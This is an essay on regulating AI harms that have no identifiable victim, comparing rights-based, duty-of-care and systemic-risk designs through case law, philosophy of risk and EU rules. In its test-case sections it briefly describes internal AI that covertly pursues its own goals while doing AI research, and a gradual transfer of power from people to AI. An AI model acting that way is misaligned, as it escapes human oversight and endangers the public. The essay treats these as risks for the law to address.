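# AI harms with no identifiable victim and the limits of rights-based regulation

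## Harms without an identifiable victim, and three ways to regulate them

Much of the law that protects people from technology relies on individuals to complain to an authority or sue, and to show that someone infringed their rights or injured them. Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) fit this approach badly because nobody can identify a particular victim, even though the harm may affect many people. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to regulate such harms, and legislators in Europe and the United States have started to write some of these proposals into law.

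A lawsuit over hiring software shows the ordinary pattern, in which an identifiable person claims a harm. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that use screening tools from Workday and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. Mobley sued for discrimination by race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Lin, 2024), the federal judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful for its unequal effects whatever anyone intended. No court has yet found that the software discriminated, but Mobley can point to a loss of his own and a statute that forbids it, which is enough to get him a hearing.

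If a company skips a safety check on a powerful model it uses only internally, and the danger to the public rises as a result, no outsider receives a rejection letter or anything else to take to court. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how AI companies internally run "helpful-only" models, which are built to comply with any request, and how such systems may have permission to read private code or start training new models. When a company sells a product, regulators learn something from users' reports, outside researchers and the press. They get none of this information about an internal system.

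Even Mobley's fellow claimants may struggle to show that they are victims, so the contrast is not clear-cut. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the suit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of filings from November 2026, Workday now argues that for the overwhelming majority of them "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. The judge will hear that argument in March 2027. Lawsuits of this kind are rare, and experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) suggest that many applicants do not know when an employer uses AI.

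### Individual, collective and societal harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, which is something in which a person, a group or a society has a stake. The setback need not be physical, so a breach of a right counts. An applicant who loses a job to a better-qualified rival suffers a setback but not a harm, because nobody has wronged them.

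Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, then separates three types of harm by whose interest suffers, and illustrates all three with a facial recognition system biased against people of colour. A man whom the system wrongly singles out suffers *individual harm*. *Collective harm* is simply the sum of that harm across everyone the system treats this way, who may have nothing in common but their skin colour. *Societal harm* is a setback to the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Everyone has that interest, whatever their colour and whether or not the system ever scans them.

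Smuha argues, mostly by example, that this is a separate interest and not only an individual one that very many people share. People who never go to court still have a stake in honest courts, and voters whom nobody manipulated still have a stake in an election whose result manipulation may have changed. A sceptic could describe both as weak individual interests spread across a population. The distinction matters little to someone writing a law, because under either description a person whom the system never directly affected will usually have no claim.

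Societal harm and harm with no identifiable victim overlap but are not the same. The biased camera system harms society, and it also has victims whom an investigator could identify. Collective harm can lack an identifiable victim when the people harmed never learn what happened to them. A risk of mass casualties has no victims yet, though it may have thousands later. A law aimed only at "societal" harm could miss the last two cases.

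### Rights, duties of care and systemic-risk duties

Regulators can choose from three broad designs, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to compare how each is enforced from start to finish.

| Design | What starts enforcement | What the enforcer has to prove | Who acts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-based | A complaint or lawsuit | Infringement of a particular person's right | That person, or a body acting for them | Correction, compensation or an order to stop |
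| Duty of care | An injury or, under some statutes, an inspection | Failure to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm; in a private claim, resulting damage as well | The injured person or an inspectorate | Damages, an order to fix the danger, or prosecution |
| Systemic-risk | A reporting date or a supervisor's review | Inadequate work to assess or reduce risks to society | A public authority | Orders to change practices, penalties, closer supervision |

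A rights-based design gives individuals legal claims and relies on them, or on bodies acting for them, to start enforcement. Privacy is the familiar example. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a woman who suspects that a credit agency still lists a debt she paid years ago can demand to see her file and have the entry corrected. If the agency refuses, she can go to the data protection authority or to court. She does not have to prove anything about how the agency treats other people, which keeps her claim simple but also means that it does not address their treatment. Smuha points out that when people consent to the use of their data, their consent does not protect others whom a company can then profile or target with what it has learned.

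A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Courts developed it in negligence cases, and legislators have since put versions of it into statutes. These duties differ in whether they can be enforced before anyone is hurt. A worker who loses a finger to an unguarded saw and sues for negligence has to show that the employer's carelessness caused the injury, so without an injury the claim fails. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also obliges employers to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable, but under that Act an inspector can order a guard onto the saw, or prosecute, even if no one has been injured.

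A systemic-risk design requires large actors to assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, under the supervision of a public authority. Bank supervision works in roughly this way. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes the approach of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees banks, insurers and most pension funds in Australia. APRA expects institutions to have three "lines of defence". First, the managers who run the business must identify and control its risks and may not delegate that responsibility. Second, specialist risk staff, independent of those managers, build the systems for measuring risk and challenge the managers' judgments. Third, independent reviewers confirm every year that the institution has followed its own framework, and every three years they examine whether the framework is still adequate. APRA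 can step in before any depositor has lost money. It accepts that some failures will happen and tries to make them less likely.

A statutory duty of care that a regulator enforces on behalf of the general public is similar to a systemic-risk duty, and in borderline cases either label fits. A duty of care usually requires a firm to act reasonably and lets it work out how, while a systemic-risk duty also requires particular tasks, such as writing assessments and reporting them. Legislators tend to impose systemic-risk duties only on firms big enough to endanger a whole sector or country.

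### Acting before the harm or after it

The designs also differ in timing, since a claim for damages comes after the harm, while an inspector or a supervisor can act before it. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, collects the arguments for acting early. After an accident, a claimant has to pay for the expertise to trace its cause through a system that is opaque for technical and often commercial reasons. The programmers may not have foreseen what their system would do, which weakens any claim that rests on foreseeability. Where losses are small and widely spread, no single person has much reason to sue. A rule that applies in advance avoids these disputes about cause and foresight, and it can change how developers build the system.

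Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, has made some of these arguments herself and finds them "often quite convincing". But she worries about what legislators give up when they choose risk regulation, her term for rules that require firms to assess and reduce risks. Such rules typically do not compensate the people who get hurt, and they work best for harms that can be counted. They also tend to assume that the technology will be used, so regulators try to fix systems that it might be better to reject. Unlike a court, which examines a failure that has already happened, a regulator who sets standards in advance has to guess how systems will fail.

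One of her cases, from American healthcare, suggests that the harm itself does not determine which design to use. Hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to pick out high-risk patients for extra care, with medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which cut the number of Black patients identified for the programme by more than half. Each patient passed over had lost something concrete, and a lawyer could have framed that loss as discrimination against a particular person. The researchers who discovered the problem treated it as a risk to reduce, and recommended choosing better data labels rather than abandoning the algorithm.

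Fry adds an objection about the slower and stranger harms. Drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, she argues that some AI technologies do not present risks in the strict sense, because nobody can calculate how likely the bad outcome is or how bad it would be. Bank supervisors can learn from a long history of failed banks, but a supervisor of frontier AI has very little comparable history. A duty to "assess" a danger that no one knows how to measure could therefore produce a lot of paperwork without making people much safer. That seems a serious worry, though it applies at least as strongly to liability after the event, which could begin only once a catastrophe had happened.

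### Three test cases

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work inside the organisation that developed it, without release to outsiders. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) are most concerned about a system that covertly pursues its own goals while the company relies on it to do AI research. Anyone might be at risk from such a system, and the people at risk would not know until something went badly wrong.

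AI that runs power, water, transport or financial infrastructure raises a different problem. A system that balances an electricity grid could make a regional blackout slightly more likely for years without any visible sign. Nobody suffers a loss until the blackout happens. Then a whole region does, but most of the losses will be too small, or too hard to trace to the software, to be worth a lawsuit.

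The third case is a gradual loss of human control, in which decisions and influence pass from people to AI systems through many steps that are each lawful and seem harmless. Smuha gives a modest example from public administration, where officials formally keep the final say but face such backlogs that carefully checking the AI's suggestion seems only to cause delay. Stix and colleagues describe a more dramatic scenario, in which a company's internal AI progress lets it build up power unnoticed and disrupts democratic institutions, suddenly or gradually.

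### Real laws mix the designs

Few statutes follow a single design. The GDPR, as Kaminski notes, combines its well-known individual rights with duties to manage risk. The EU's AI Act relies more on risk management, although its stated aims include respect for fundamental rights. The main mechanisms that Fry describes come from product regulation. Before putting a "high-risk" system on the market, its developer must set up a risk-management process, pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) and register the system in an EU database. As part of that process, the developer must identify risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The Act adds duties about systemic risk for the largest general-purpose models.

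Public regulation can also be worded so that it requires an individual victim, as Smuha found in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. Its ban on manipulative AI applied only where the manipulation caused "physical or psychological harm", so it would not have covered a campaign that damaged an election without harming any voter in these ways. The proposal also gave citizens and civil society groups no right to complain to the supervisory authority. Legislators fixed some of this before adopting the Act in 2024. Anyone may now complain to a market surveillance authority, and the ban covers "significant harm" more broadly, but the harm must still be to a person or a group of persons.

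Anyone drafting or judging an AI law can start by asking whose interest the harm sets back and why nobody can complain about it. A drafter who skips this step may create a right that no one can use. The next question is whether an individual right could cover the harm, perhaps with looser rules on who may sue. If it could not, the drafter has to write a duty of care or a systemic-risk duty, and decide whom it binds and what counts as a breach. Testing the draft against internal deployment, infrastructure and gradual loss of control will reveal gaps that are easy to miss in the abstract. Because a duty that protects everyone may have no one watching for breaches, the law also has to give someone that job, along with the access and money to do it.

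## Finding out why nobody can complain

A harm can lack an identifiable victim for at least five reasons. Each person's loss may be too small to be worth claiming. People may be unable to discover or prove what happened to them. A danger may not have hurt anyone yet. The damage may be to something everyone shares, such as the ability to hold a government to account. And some of the people who will suffer may not have been born. Anyone drafting a law has to work out which reason applies, because a remedy that works for one is often useless for another. For example, letting consumers sue as a group helps if millions of them have each lost a little money, but not if the danger is an accident that has not happened.

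### Losses too small to claim

Suppose a company's billing software overcharges 50 million customers by 2 euros each. The company takes 100 million euros, and every customer has a valid legal claim to the 2 euros. But if a claim costs 20 euros in fees and lost time, even a customer who wins loses 18 euros by suing. If one customer in a thousand sues anyway, on principle, the company repays 100,000 euros and keeps 99.9 million.

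Smuha calls this the *threshold problem*, in which people are unlikely to challenge a practice if their own harm seems insignificant or too small to justify the cost. These customers already have a right, so a new one would not help them. The law could make it cheap for them to combine their claims, or let a regulator fine the company at least 100 million euros. The fine would remove the company's profit, but customers would receive none of the money unless the regulator could also order refunds.

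Combining the claims achieves little if customers have signed them away. In what Smuha calls the *egocentrism problem*, people consent to a practice, or put up with it, in exchange for something they want, which also undermines anyone trying to bring a case on their behalf. The name is a little harsh, since Smuha also points out that privacy notices often leave people unaware of what they have agreed to. A drafter can protect both those who knowingly accept the trade and those who don't understand it by making their rights impossible to waive.

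### Harm that people cannot see or prove

Smuha's *knowledge gap problem* has two parts. Because AI systems are opaque, and companies often do not reveal how they use these systems, people may never notice that a system has harmed them. If they do notice, they still have to demonstrate the harm and its cause. A duty to tell job applicants about screening software would solve only the first part. An applicant who knows that software scored her still cannot show that she was rejected because of the score, unless the employer kept records and she, or someone acting for her, can see them.

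Proof becomes harder still when many people contribute to the harm. Smuha finds this "many hands" problem at three levels: components from different makers interact within the system, different staff handle parts of the process within the organisation that uses it, and several organisations may use the same system and affect one another's results. For example, a benefits office might buy a fraud score from one firm and case-handling software from another, and pass its warnings on to the tax authority. A family that wrongly loses its benefits may be unable to say which of them made the mistake, and Smuha warns that there may not be a single cause. The law can make one named organisation answerable for the whole process, so that the family does not have to find out who was at fault.

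Some effects also become visible only after years of repeated use, and no individual case looks serious. To address this, Smuha takes as a model the European Environment Agency, which gathers independent information about the environment for governments and the public. A similar body for AI could notice a pattern that no single claimant would see. It would not give anyone a remedy, so it would have to work alongside an authority that can act on what it finds.

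### A danger that has not hurt anyone yet

Suppose an AI system creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100,000 people. That is an average of 10 deaths a year. If a factory killed 10 people every year, some of their families would sue. The AI system would probably leave no bereaved families to sue, because even if the risk stayed the same for a century, there would be about a 99 percent chance that it killed nobody.

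This is awkward for anyone who wants to wait for victims before making rules. Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, told a World Economic Forum meeting in 2023 that "we shouldn't regulate AI until we see some meaningful harm", a remark quoted at the head of *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature* (Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert, 2024). Waiting has some appeal when harms are frequent and modest, because regulators can learn from the early cases. For the system above, it would mean doing nothing until 100,000 people had died.

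People in danger cannot sue in negligence over the risk itself, because a claim fails without an injury. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2022) argue for changing that rule. Philosophers have asked whether exposure to a risk might itself count as harm. Rowe observes in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that if only people who have suffered harm can claim compensation, treating risk as harm would create many more claims.

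Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that risk is itself a harm. She writes that people "have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks" (quoted in Rowe), so whoever inflicts a risk damages that interest and lowers the victim's "baseline welfare". Part of her case is that people prefer, other things being equal, not to face a chance of harm, so if thwarting a preference makes someone worse off, imposing a risk does too. On this view, a risk harms the person exposed to it even if the accident never happens.

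Perry, in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, denies that imposing a risk of physical harm is in itself a harm. One of Perry's objections is that people can prefer almost anything, so someone could prefer the risky option. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, thinks this objection fails because anyone who believes that welfare depends on what each person wants already accepts that the same event can be bad for one person and not for another.

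Bowen's own objection seems stronger. He borrows the example of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes skiing, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, people usually want to avoid risk only because they do not want to get hurt. If they come through unhurt, it is hard to see how the unmet wish has made them worse off.

Rowe gives another argument against the claim. A man sits on a park bench, unaware that a gun will shoot him if a lottery machine with twenty balls draws number 13. Suppose a perfect predictor knew that 13 would not come up. Someone looking after the man's interests who knew of this prediction would pay nothing to switch the machine off. Rowe concludes that the risk itself does not set back his interests.

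The best reply is Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, which treats an objective probability as the best judgement anyone could possibly make from the facts. If a perfect prediction was possible, the probability of number 13 was zero, so the man faced no risk and his case is no evidence about people who do. If not, his guardian might well pay to remove the danger. This preserves the idea that risk can be harm, but it is of little use to a court, since Rowe also points out that people usually cannot tell what objective risk they are imposing.

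Zhou defends the desire-based view in *Undesirably risky affairs* but concedes that most writers reject it. A legislator does not have to settle the matter, because the wrongness of imposing a risk is enough to justify forbidding it, even if the risk itself is not a harm. Bowen starts with the example of a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun does not fire, but he thinks everyone should agree that what she does matters morally. Rowe likewise accepts that imposing a risk can be wrong without being harmful.

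Even if everyone accepted Finkelstein's argument, it would do little for the people exposed to the AI accident. If the danger is spread evenly over a country of 50 million, each person's chance of dying from it is 1 in 5 million a year. A court that valued a life at 5 million euros would value each claim at 1 euro a year, which would bring back the threshold problem.

Regulators can make a related mistake if they look only at each person's chance of dying, because 1 in 5 million sounds negligible even when it amounts to 10 deaths a year. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that regulators should stop relying on "frequentist" risk, meaning how often the bad outcome occurs among similar people. Like Perry, Adler does not think imposing a frequentist risk should make anyone liable where liability requires harm.

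Perry's more useful point for drafting laws is that we can't say what risk one person has imposed on another before deciding what the person acting ought to have known. An AI developer that runs no safety tests may have very little evidence of danger and could sincerely report that it knows of none. A law against imposing unreasonable risks therefore has to specify what the developer must find out.

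### Damage to something everyone shares

Smuha calls this kind of damage societal harm. For example, if officials approve AI recommendations they do not understand, public decisions become less accountable for everyone. The philosopher Joseph Raz explains why one natural response, giving everyone a right to accountable government, may not work.

Raz (1988) holds in *The Nature of Rights* that a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason to hold someone else under a duty. One person's interest in not being tortured easily passes this test. *Responsibilities that Do Not Derive from Rights* (2008), an essay on Raz's ethics, quotes an example that usually fails it. Everyone who lives in a beautiful, prosperous and tolerant town benefits from it, but few people think that one resident's interest is enough to oblige all the others to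 keep it that way. The interests of all the residents together might justify the duty, but then no resident can base a claim on their own interest alone.

Raz did not think people may therefore ruin the town. In another of his examples, the owner of a Van Gogh has a duty to preserve the painting although nobody has a right to its preservation. His chapter *Right‐Based Moralities* (1986) holds that some fundamental duties do not derive from rights. By the same reasoning, a legislature can impose a duty to protect elections, for example, without first finding an individual to whom the duty is owed.

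Some critics think Raz's test leaves more room for rights than the town example suggests. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, accepts the test and still concludes that there is a right to clean air, because each person's interest in it is strong enough to justify duties on others, even though everyone breathes the same air. Marmor contrasts clean air with goods such as culture, solidarity or a lively party, which people can enjoy only together with others who value them.

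The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that goods of this kind have worth only for the group, so no individual could have a right to them. Marmor answers that such goods do benefit individuals, just as a lively party is good for the guests and not for the party itself. His own moral worry is that a right to a flourishing culture would oblige other people to value that culture, which a liberal society should rarely demand.

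Democracy is on Marmor's list of such goods, but his worry seems weaker there. An official can keep proper records and give reasons for a decision without having any particular feelings about democracy. Raz thinks that the old right to political participation now justifies a new moral duty on governments to publish their plans and the reasons for their decisions, because modern bureaucracies have become so complex. A drafter could extend the idea to public decisions made with AI.

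This is probably the best reply to Raz's pessimism about shared goods, though it covers only part of the problem. A citizen who can demand reasons may get a well-written explanation from an agency whose staff no longer understand their own decisions. Someone has to measure whether that is happening across a whole government. Smuha suggests breaking an abstract interest such as the rule of law into parts that can be assessed, as the World Justice Project does for different countries in its Rule of Law Index.

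Another possibility is to give the right to a group. *Taking Group Rights Carefully* applies Raz's definition to communities and finds no logical reason why a community could not have interests of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* also describes a version in which the members hold the right jointly. *Group rights and shared interests* raises the difficulty that this version treats nations and stamp collectors alike, as collections of people with a common interest. In practice, a small community can appoint someone to speak for it, but the government usually speaks for society as a whole, and it may be the body that has become less accountable.

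### People who do not exist yet

Derek Parfit described a deeper problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A community chooses a cheap energy policy and buries nuclear waste where it will be safe for several centuries. Much later, an earthquake releases radiation and kills thousands of people, whose lives have still been worth living. The policy seems obviously to have harmed them, yet they would never have existed under a safer one. A different policy would have changed how people lived, whom they met and when they had children, so after a few centuries entirely different people would have been alive.

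Bowen uses a standard definition of harm, under which an event harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. By that definition, it is hard to say that the policy harmed anyone, provided the victims' lives were worth living. This *non-identity problem* troubles anyone who thinks an act can be bad only if it is bad for a particular person.

Parfit did not conclude that the policy was acceptable. For choices that leave the number of people unchanged, he proposed comparing how well off people are in each outcome, whoever they turn out to be. The risky policy has the worse outcome if the people who live under it have worse lives than the people who would have existed without it. A statute can adopt this approach by requiring protection for whoever is alive at the time.

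James Woodward defended individual rights against the problem in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986). He imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. In the same way, later generations could have rights that a reckless policy violates even though they owe their existence to it. That seems the best reply for someone who wants to keep a rights-based view, but it leaves open who should bring the case today on behalf of victims who cannot bring it themselves.

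This problem concerns only people whose existence depends on the choice, so lawmakers should not overstate its importance when they discuss AI. A catastrophe twenty years from now would kill many people who are already alive, and it would clearly harm them. The problem matters more for changes that last for generations, such as a transfer of power from people to machines.

### Experiments on identifiable victims

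Laws against harms of this kind may also be weak because people care less about victims they cannot identify. Deborah Small and George Loewenstein tested a minimal form of this idea in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003). In a laboratory game, some participants lost their money in a random draw, and others could share theirs with someone who had lost. They gave more when that person had already been drawn than when the draw was about to happen, although they learned nothing about the person either way. In a field experiment, people also gave more to a housing charity when told that it had already chosen the family they would help than when told that it would choose later.

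A better-known experiment with Paul Slovic, reported in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), used richer descriptions. The researchers paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then gave them a charity appeal. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, donated $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa donated $1.14. People who received both donated $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of the story.

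Later work suggests the effect is much smaller. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 estimates in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016) and found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that having an identifiable victim explains about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was larger when people saw a photograph of a single child in poverty.

*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), by Maximilian Maier and colleagues, then repeated parts of the Rokia study online with about a thousand people. It found no effect, and its estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a tiny one. The replication does not quite refute the original, because its participants made hypothetical donations, whereas the original participants gave real money. The paper also reanalysed the 2016 data and found signs that researchers had published positive results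 more readily.

These experiments are weak evidence about how regulators behave. They measured small gifts by members of the public, who had no special training and nobody to answer to, whereas a safety official works with accident statistics every day and has a legal duty to act on them. Identifiable victims may still help to get a law passed, for example when a bereaved parent addresses a parliament, but donations to charity are weak evidence for that too. The practical obstacles to a lawsuit explain the lack of complaints well enough without psychology.

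### Sorting the three test cases

This checklist of five causes may well be incomplete. Cocito and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, warn that people who start from fixed categories such as risk, harm and damage can overlook problems that do not fit them. They advise starting with what people have noticed, even if it is only a feeling that something is wrong. A drafter might ask nurses, grid engineers or benefits staff what worries them about a system, then sort the answers.

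Most real cases have more than one cause, and the cause can change over time. For example, the danger of a blackout turns into millions of small losses once the power fails. A law that covered only one of these stages would not cover the other. Gradual loss of human control is the most mixed case, since it combines at least three of the five causes.

| Test case | Main reason nobody can complain | Other reasons | What the law would have to supply |
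|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The danger has not hurt anyone yet | Outsiders do not know what the company is running | A duty that applies before any injury, and a way for an authority to see inside the company |
| AI in infrastructure, before a failure | The danger has not hurt anyone yet | Users cannot see that the risk has risen | Safety requirements and inspection |
| AI in infrastructure, after a failure | Most losses are too small to claim | Victims cannot trace the failure to the software | Records, an official investigation, and combined claims or a fine |
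| Gradual loss of human control | The damage is to shared institutions | Many organisations contribute; people accept each step; some of those affected are not yet born | Long-term monitoring, and duties on institutions that individuals cannot waive |

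## Testing whether an individual could bring a claim

A drafter who suspects that an existing right already covers a harm can check by imagining one person trying to use that right. The person has to learn of the harm, show that it affected them personally, prove what caused it, and obtain a remedy that changes what the company does. Failing at any one of these steps is usually enough to lose, and identifying the step where the claim fails shows the drafter what to fix.

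Elena, an imaginary customer in Vienna, asks her bank for a small loan. The bank's software predicts that she will default, and the bank turns her down. Because she knows who refused her and what she lost, she is about as well placed to bring a claim as anyone harmed by AI is likely to be.

### Learning of the harm

Elena knows that the bank refused her but not why. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, describes how the EU Court of Justice applied this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A woman applied for a phone contract, and an algorithm judged her financially unreliable. The company refused to give her the reasons when she asked, partly to protect its trade secrets. The court held that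 the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually used.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a similar right. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the current text, which covers only decisions based on the output of a system on the Act's high-risk list. That list includes credit scoring and recruitment, but Article 86 excludes the infrastructure systems on it. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so Article 86 adds most when a bank employee makes the final decision with the software's help.

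Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. It is hard to see how anyone could insist on an explanation of a "high-risk" system before then. The duty to tell people that such a system is helping to make decisions about them also starts on that date. Even after that, the Act will not apply to high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

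These rights also depend on people having a reason to ask. Elena has one because the bank sent her a refusal. Someone who never saw a job advertisement because software filtered it out does not know there is a decision to question. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, which would help people like Elena but probably not the person who missed the advertisement.

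### Being personally affected

Federal courts in the United States hear claims only from people with standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). According to Oyez's case summary, a car dealer's credit check wrongly flagged Sergio Ramirez as being on a government list of people with whom American companies may not do business, so he and his wife bought the car in her name. The credit agency TransUnion had matched him to the list by name alone, and it had made the same mistake with thousands of other people.

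Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself. One of their claims was that TransUnion had not taken enough care to keep the false alerts out of their files. SCOTUSblog reports that the court allowed this claim for the 1,853 people whose credit reports had gone to businesses. The court rejected it for the other 6,332, whose files contained the alert but had not gone to anyone during the period in question. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared those files to an insulting letter left in a drawer. Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* quotes him as writing, "A letter that is not sent does not harm anyone".

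The majority based this on the separation of powers. Federal courts resolve disputes between people who have something at stake, and they have no general power to oversee private companies. Four of the nine justices dissented. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that people whose reports never left TransUnion had also been harmed. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the court was ruling, for the first time, that the Constitution forbids people to sue even though Congress has allowed them to, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reports.

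Kagan's objection matters for AI laws because Congress could give every American the right to sue a developer that skips a safety test, and most of them still could not use that right in federal court. The Constitution's limit does not bind state courts, so they could still hear such cases, as Thomas pointed out. A state legislature therefore has more freedom than Congress to allow private lawsuits over AI risks.

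People who fear a future harm have even more trouble bringing a claim. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations who often spoke to people abroad challenged a U.S. law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications. They expected the government to intercept their own conversations too. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this injury was not "certainly impending". It would happen only if the government targeted their contacts, used this law to do so, won approval from a special court, succeeded in the interception, and caught the plaintiffs' side of the conversation.

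This test is very demanding. If each of those five steps were 90 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five would be about 59 percent, which makes the harm likely but far from certain. Dissenting in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), Justice Breyer argued that the interception was as likely as most future events that common sense lets us predict. The majority also rejected the argument that these plaintiffs should have standing because otherwise nobody could challenge the programme.

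The European Court of Human Rights starts from a similar rule. Under Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights, applicants must claim to be victims of a violation themselves. They cannot bring an *actio popularis*, a case brought on the public's behalf by someone not personally affected. *Article 34 Potential victims* (2026), a guide by the court's registry, explains that people who fear a future violation can bring a case only in highly exceptional circumstances. They need "reasonable and convincing evidence" that the violation is likely to affect them personally. A man ordered deported to a country where he would face inhuman treatment can meet this test.

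In *A.M. and Others v. Poland* (2023), a group of Polish women challenged a ruling that had restricted access to abortion, arguing that it put all women of child-bearing age at risk. Some said that medical conditions raised their risk of foetal malformation but supplied no medical evidence. Others were planning a pregnancy and described their stress and anguish. The European Court of Human Rights found the consequences for each of them too remote and abstract for them to bring a claim. Someone worried about an AI accident would probably also fail, since even women directly subject to a restriction on abortion could not show enough personal risk.

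Strasbourg is much more generous when a government acts in secret. The applicant in the European Court of Human Rights' *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) complained that Russia's system for intercepting mobile phone calls violated his privacy. He could not prove that anyone had listened to him. The court still accepted him as a victim, using a test that the European Court of Human Rights' *Terrorism Surveillance measures* (2025) sets out:

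- The court checks whether the surveillance law could apply to the applicant, either because they belong to a group it targets or because it covers everyone who uses a service.
- It then checks whether people who suspect surveillance have an effective remedy in their own country. If they do not, the applicant need not show any particular risk. If they do, the applicant must show that their personal situation puts them at risk.

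*Zakharov* and *Clapper* treat secrecy in almost opposite ways. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because secrecy kept them from proving their injury. In *Zakharov*, the Strasbourg court treated secrecy as a reason to relax that requirement. The Strasbourg approach seems better for secret systems, since under *Clapper* a government becomes harder to sue as it gets better at keeping its secret. It also gives governments a reason to set up a proper complaints body, because fewer people can then bring claims in Strasbourg.

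Zakharov's argument would not transfer easily to a claim against a private AI company. He could point to a law that applied to every mobile phone user in Russia, whereas companies usually publish nothing that shows whom their internal practices cover. The Convention also binds states, not companies, so when a Romanian employer read a worker's private messages, the court considered whether the state had protected him. Elena could likewise use the Convention only against Austria, for failing to protect her from the bank. And if a danger threatens everyone, the court may refuse to treat the whole population as potential victims, as it did over climate change.

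### Proving the cause

The plaintiffs in *Clapper* also said they had already lost money. Some had flown abroad to talk to clients in person because they no longer trusted the phone. Hunton's *Supreme Court Finds Lack of Standing to Challenge Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* reports that the court found these costs were not "fairly traceable" to the law. The government had other legal powers to listen to the same calls, so the plaintiffs might have taken the same precautions without this law. The court added that people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a danger that is not certainly impending.

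Elena, like the job applicant scored by software, has to show that the score changed the decision. An explanation of the decision may not show what would have happened with a different score, so she may need an expert to rerun her application with the mistake corrected.

In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a person seeking compensation under the GDPR must show a breach of the regulation, damage, and a causal link between them. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to predict people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. It inferred that one man was likely to favour a particular party, which offended him, and he claimed 1,000 euros for his distress. The court ruled that the breach alone did not entitle him to compensation, but that national courts could not reject a claim just because the distress was not serious enough.

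This is noticeably wider than *TransUnion*. The postal service had not passed its prediction to third parties, so in an American federal court the man would have been in much the same position as the 6,332 people whose credit files were never sent out. In Europe he could still win if he proved that the prediction had upset him. Later in 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the same court accepted that a well-founded fear of someone misusing your data can itself count as damage.

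That opening is still too narrow to cover most AI risks. The claimant needs a breach involving their own personal data and distress caused by that breach, so a person frightened by reports of dangerous AI in general meets neither requirement.

### Getting a remedy that changes the conduct

A claimant can win without changing the system. TransUnion eventually removed the alert from any future reports about Ramirez, which solved his problem but didn't help the other 8,184 people. If Elena proves that her score was wrong, the bank can correct it, lend her the money and keep using the same software.

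Damages can change a company's behaviour if they cost more than fixing the problem. If a court had awarded 1,000 dollars per person in the *TransUnion* case, the company would have owed about 8.2 million dollars to the whole class, or about 1.9 million if only the people whose reports went to businesses could recover. A rule about who counts as injured can therefore weaken the incentive to be careful even when some victims win.

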